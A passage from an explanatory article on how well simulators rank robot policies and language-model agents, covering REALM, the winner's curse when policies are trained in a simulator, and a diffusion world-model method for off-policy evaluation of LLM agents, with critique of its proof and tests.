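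REALM was the only simulator in which the changes lowered policies' performance in roughly the same order as in reality, where new objects hurt most, followed by layout changes. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt far more than new objects. The paper concludes that policies should fail in a good simulator for the same reasons they fail in the real world. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only three simulators.

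Fine-tuning the policies briefly on data from REALM raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, probably because the unfamiliar look of the simulated images was no longer enough to make them fail. Too much fine-tuning made the policies memorise fixed movements and hid their real weaknesses. Fine-tuning also means that the simulated score is for an adapted copy of the policy, not the one on the robot.

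### New policies trained in the simulator

Validating a simulator shows only how well it evaluates the policies tested. *Physical AI* warns that published agreement between simulated and real results does not extend to individual episodes or to unseen families of policies. The risk of misjudging a policy is greatest when it was trained inside the simulator, because training favors policies that the simulator overrates (the winner's curse).

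Suppose the engineer uses Simulator 1, which ranked the four invented policies perfectly, to train a fifth policy, E. Policy E scores 0.60 in simulation but succeeds only 40% of the time in reality. The simulator now ranks E first, although E is fourth of the five in reality. The Spearman correlation falls from 1 to 0.4 and the MMRV rises from 0 to 0.24, even though the simulator hasn't changed.

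A simulator that predicts motion more accurately may not produce better policies. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested fine-tuned copies of a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. Every copy predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but most of the copies produced worse policies. The policies that failed had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the policy supplied with the simulator. The researchers could not establish the cause.

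An engineer who plans to choose between policies trained in a simulator should therefore include such policies when validating the simulator. After each new round of training, a few real-world trials of the new top-ranked policy show whether the ranking still holds.

### Ranking language-model agents from logs

Language-model agents carry out tasks such as shopping on a website by reading text and writing commands. Testing a new agent live can be expensive, and some of its actions cannot be undone. Importance weights rarely help, because over a whole episode they can span many orders of magnitude. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, instead learn a simulator from the log:

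1. Convert each logged observation, such as the text of a web page, into a list of 64 numbers.
2. Train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a prediction step by step, to generate the next observation from the history and the latest action. Train other parts of the network to predict the reward and the end of the episode.
3. Train an adapter that translates the lists of numbers into input that the new agent can read.
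4. Let the agent and the simulator take turns for up to 30 steps. While generating an observation, steer it towards futures in which the agent's actions are likely.
5. Average the predicted rewards, usually over 32 simulated episodes.

The steering in step 4 is questionable because, in a real environment, the next web page depends on what the agent has done, not on what it is likely to do later. According to the paper, the steered simulator reproduces the new agent's true distribution of episodes if it has a perfect model of the log. But the proof leaves out the division by the old agent's action probabilities, so the claim holds only if the old agent gave every logged sequence of actions the same probability.

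Liu and colleagues tested the method on four text-based benchmarks, which covered answering questions by searching, science experiments, household tasks and online shopping. They used between 256 and 744 logged episodes per test. For each agent, they made five versions that replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, and checked whether the simulator ranked the versions correctly.

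Over six tests, the average Spearman correlation was 0.82, and the lowest was 0.67. Self-normalised importance sampling averaged 0.48, fitted Q-evaluation 0.10, the doubly robust estimator −0.15 and ordinary importance sampling −0.61. Most tests had only five versions, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for one household test runs from −0.91 to 1.

The test is also easier than choosing between real agents, because an agent that acts at random more often will usually do worse. Ranking the versions by their share of random actions would probably work about as well, without using the log. A sixth test, which combined versions of two different agents, gave a correlation of 0.81, with an interval of 0.23 to 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested rankings and not the accuracy of the predicted values, and have no bound on the method's error. They suggest using the method to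 narrow the field, then doing a small number of live runs with the agents that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart.
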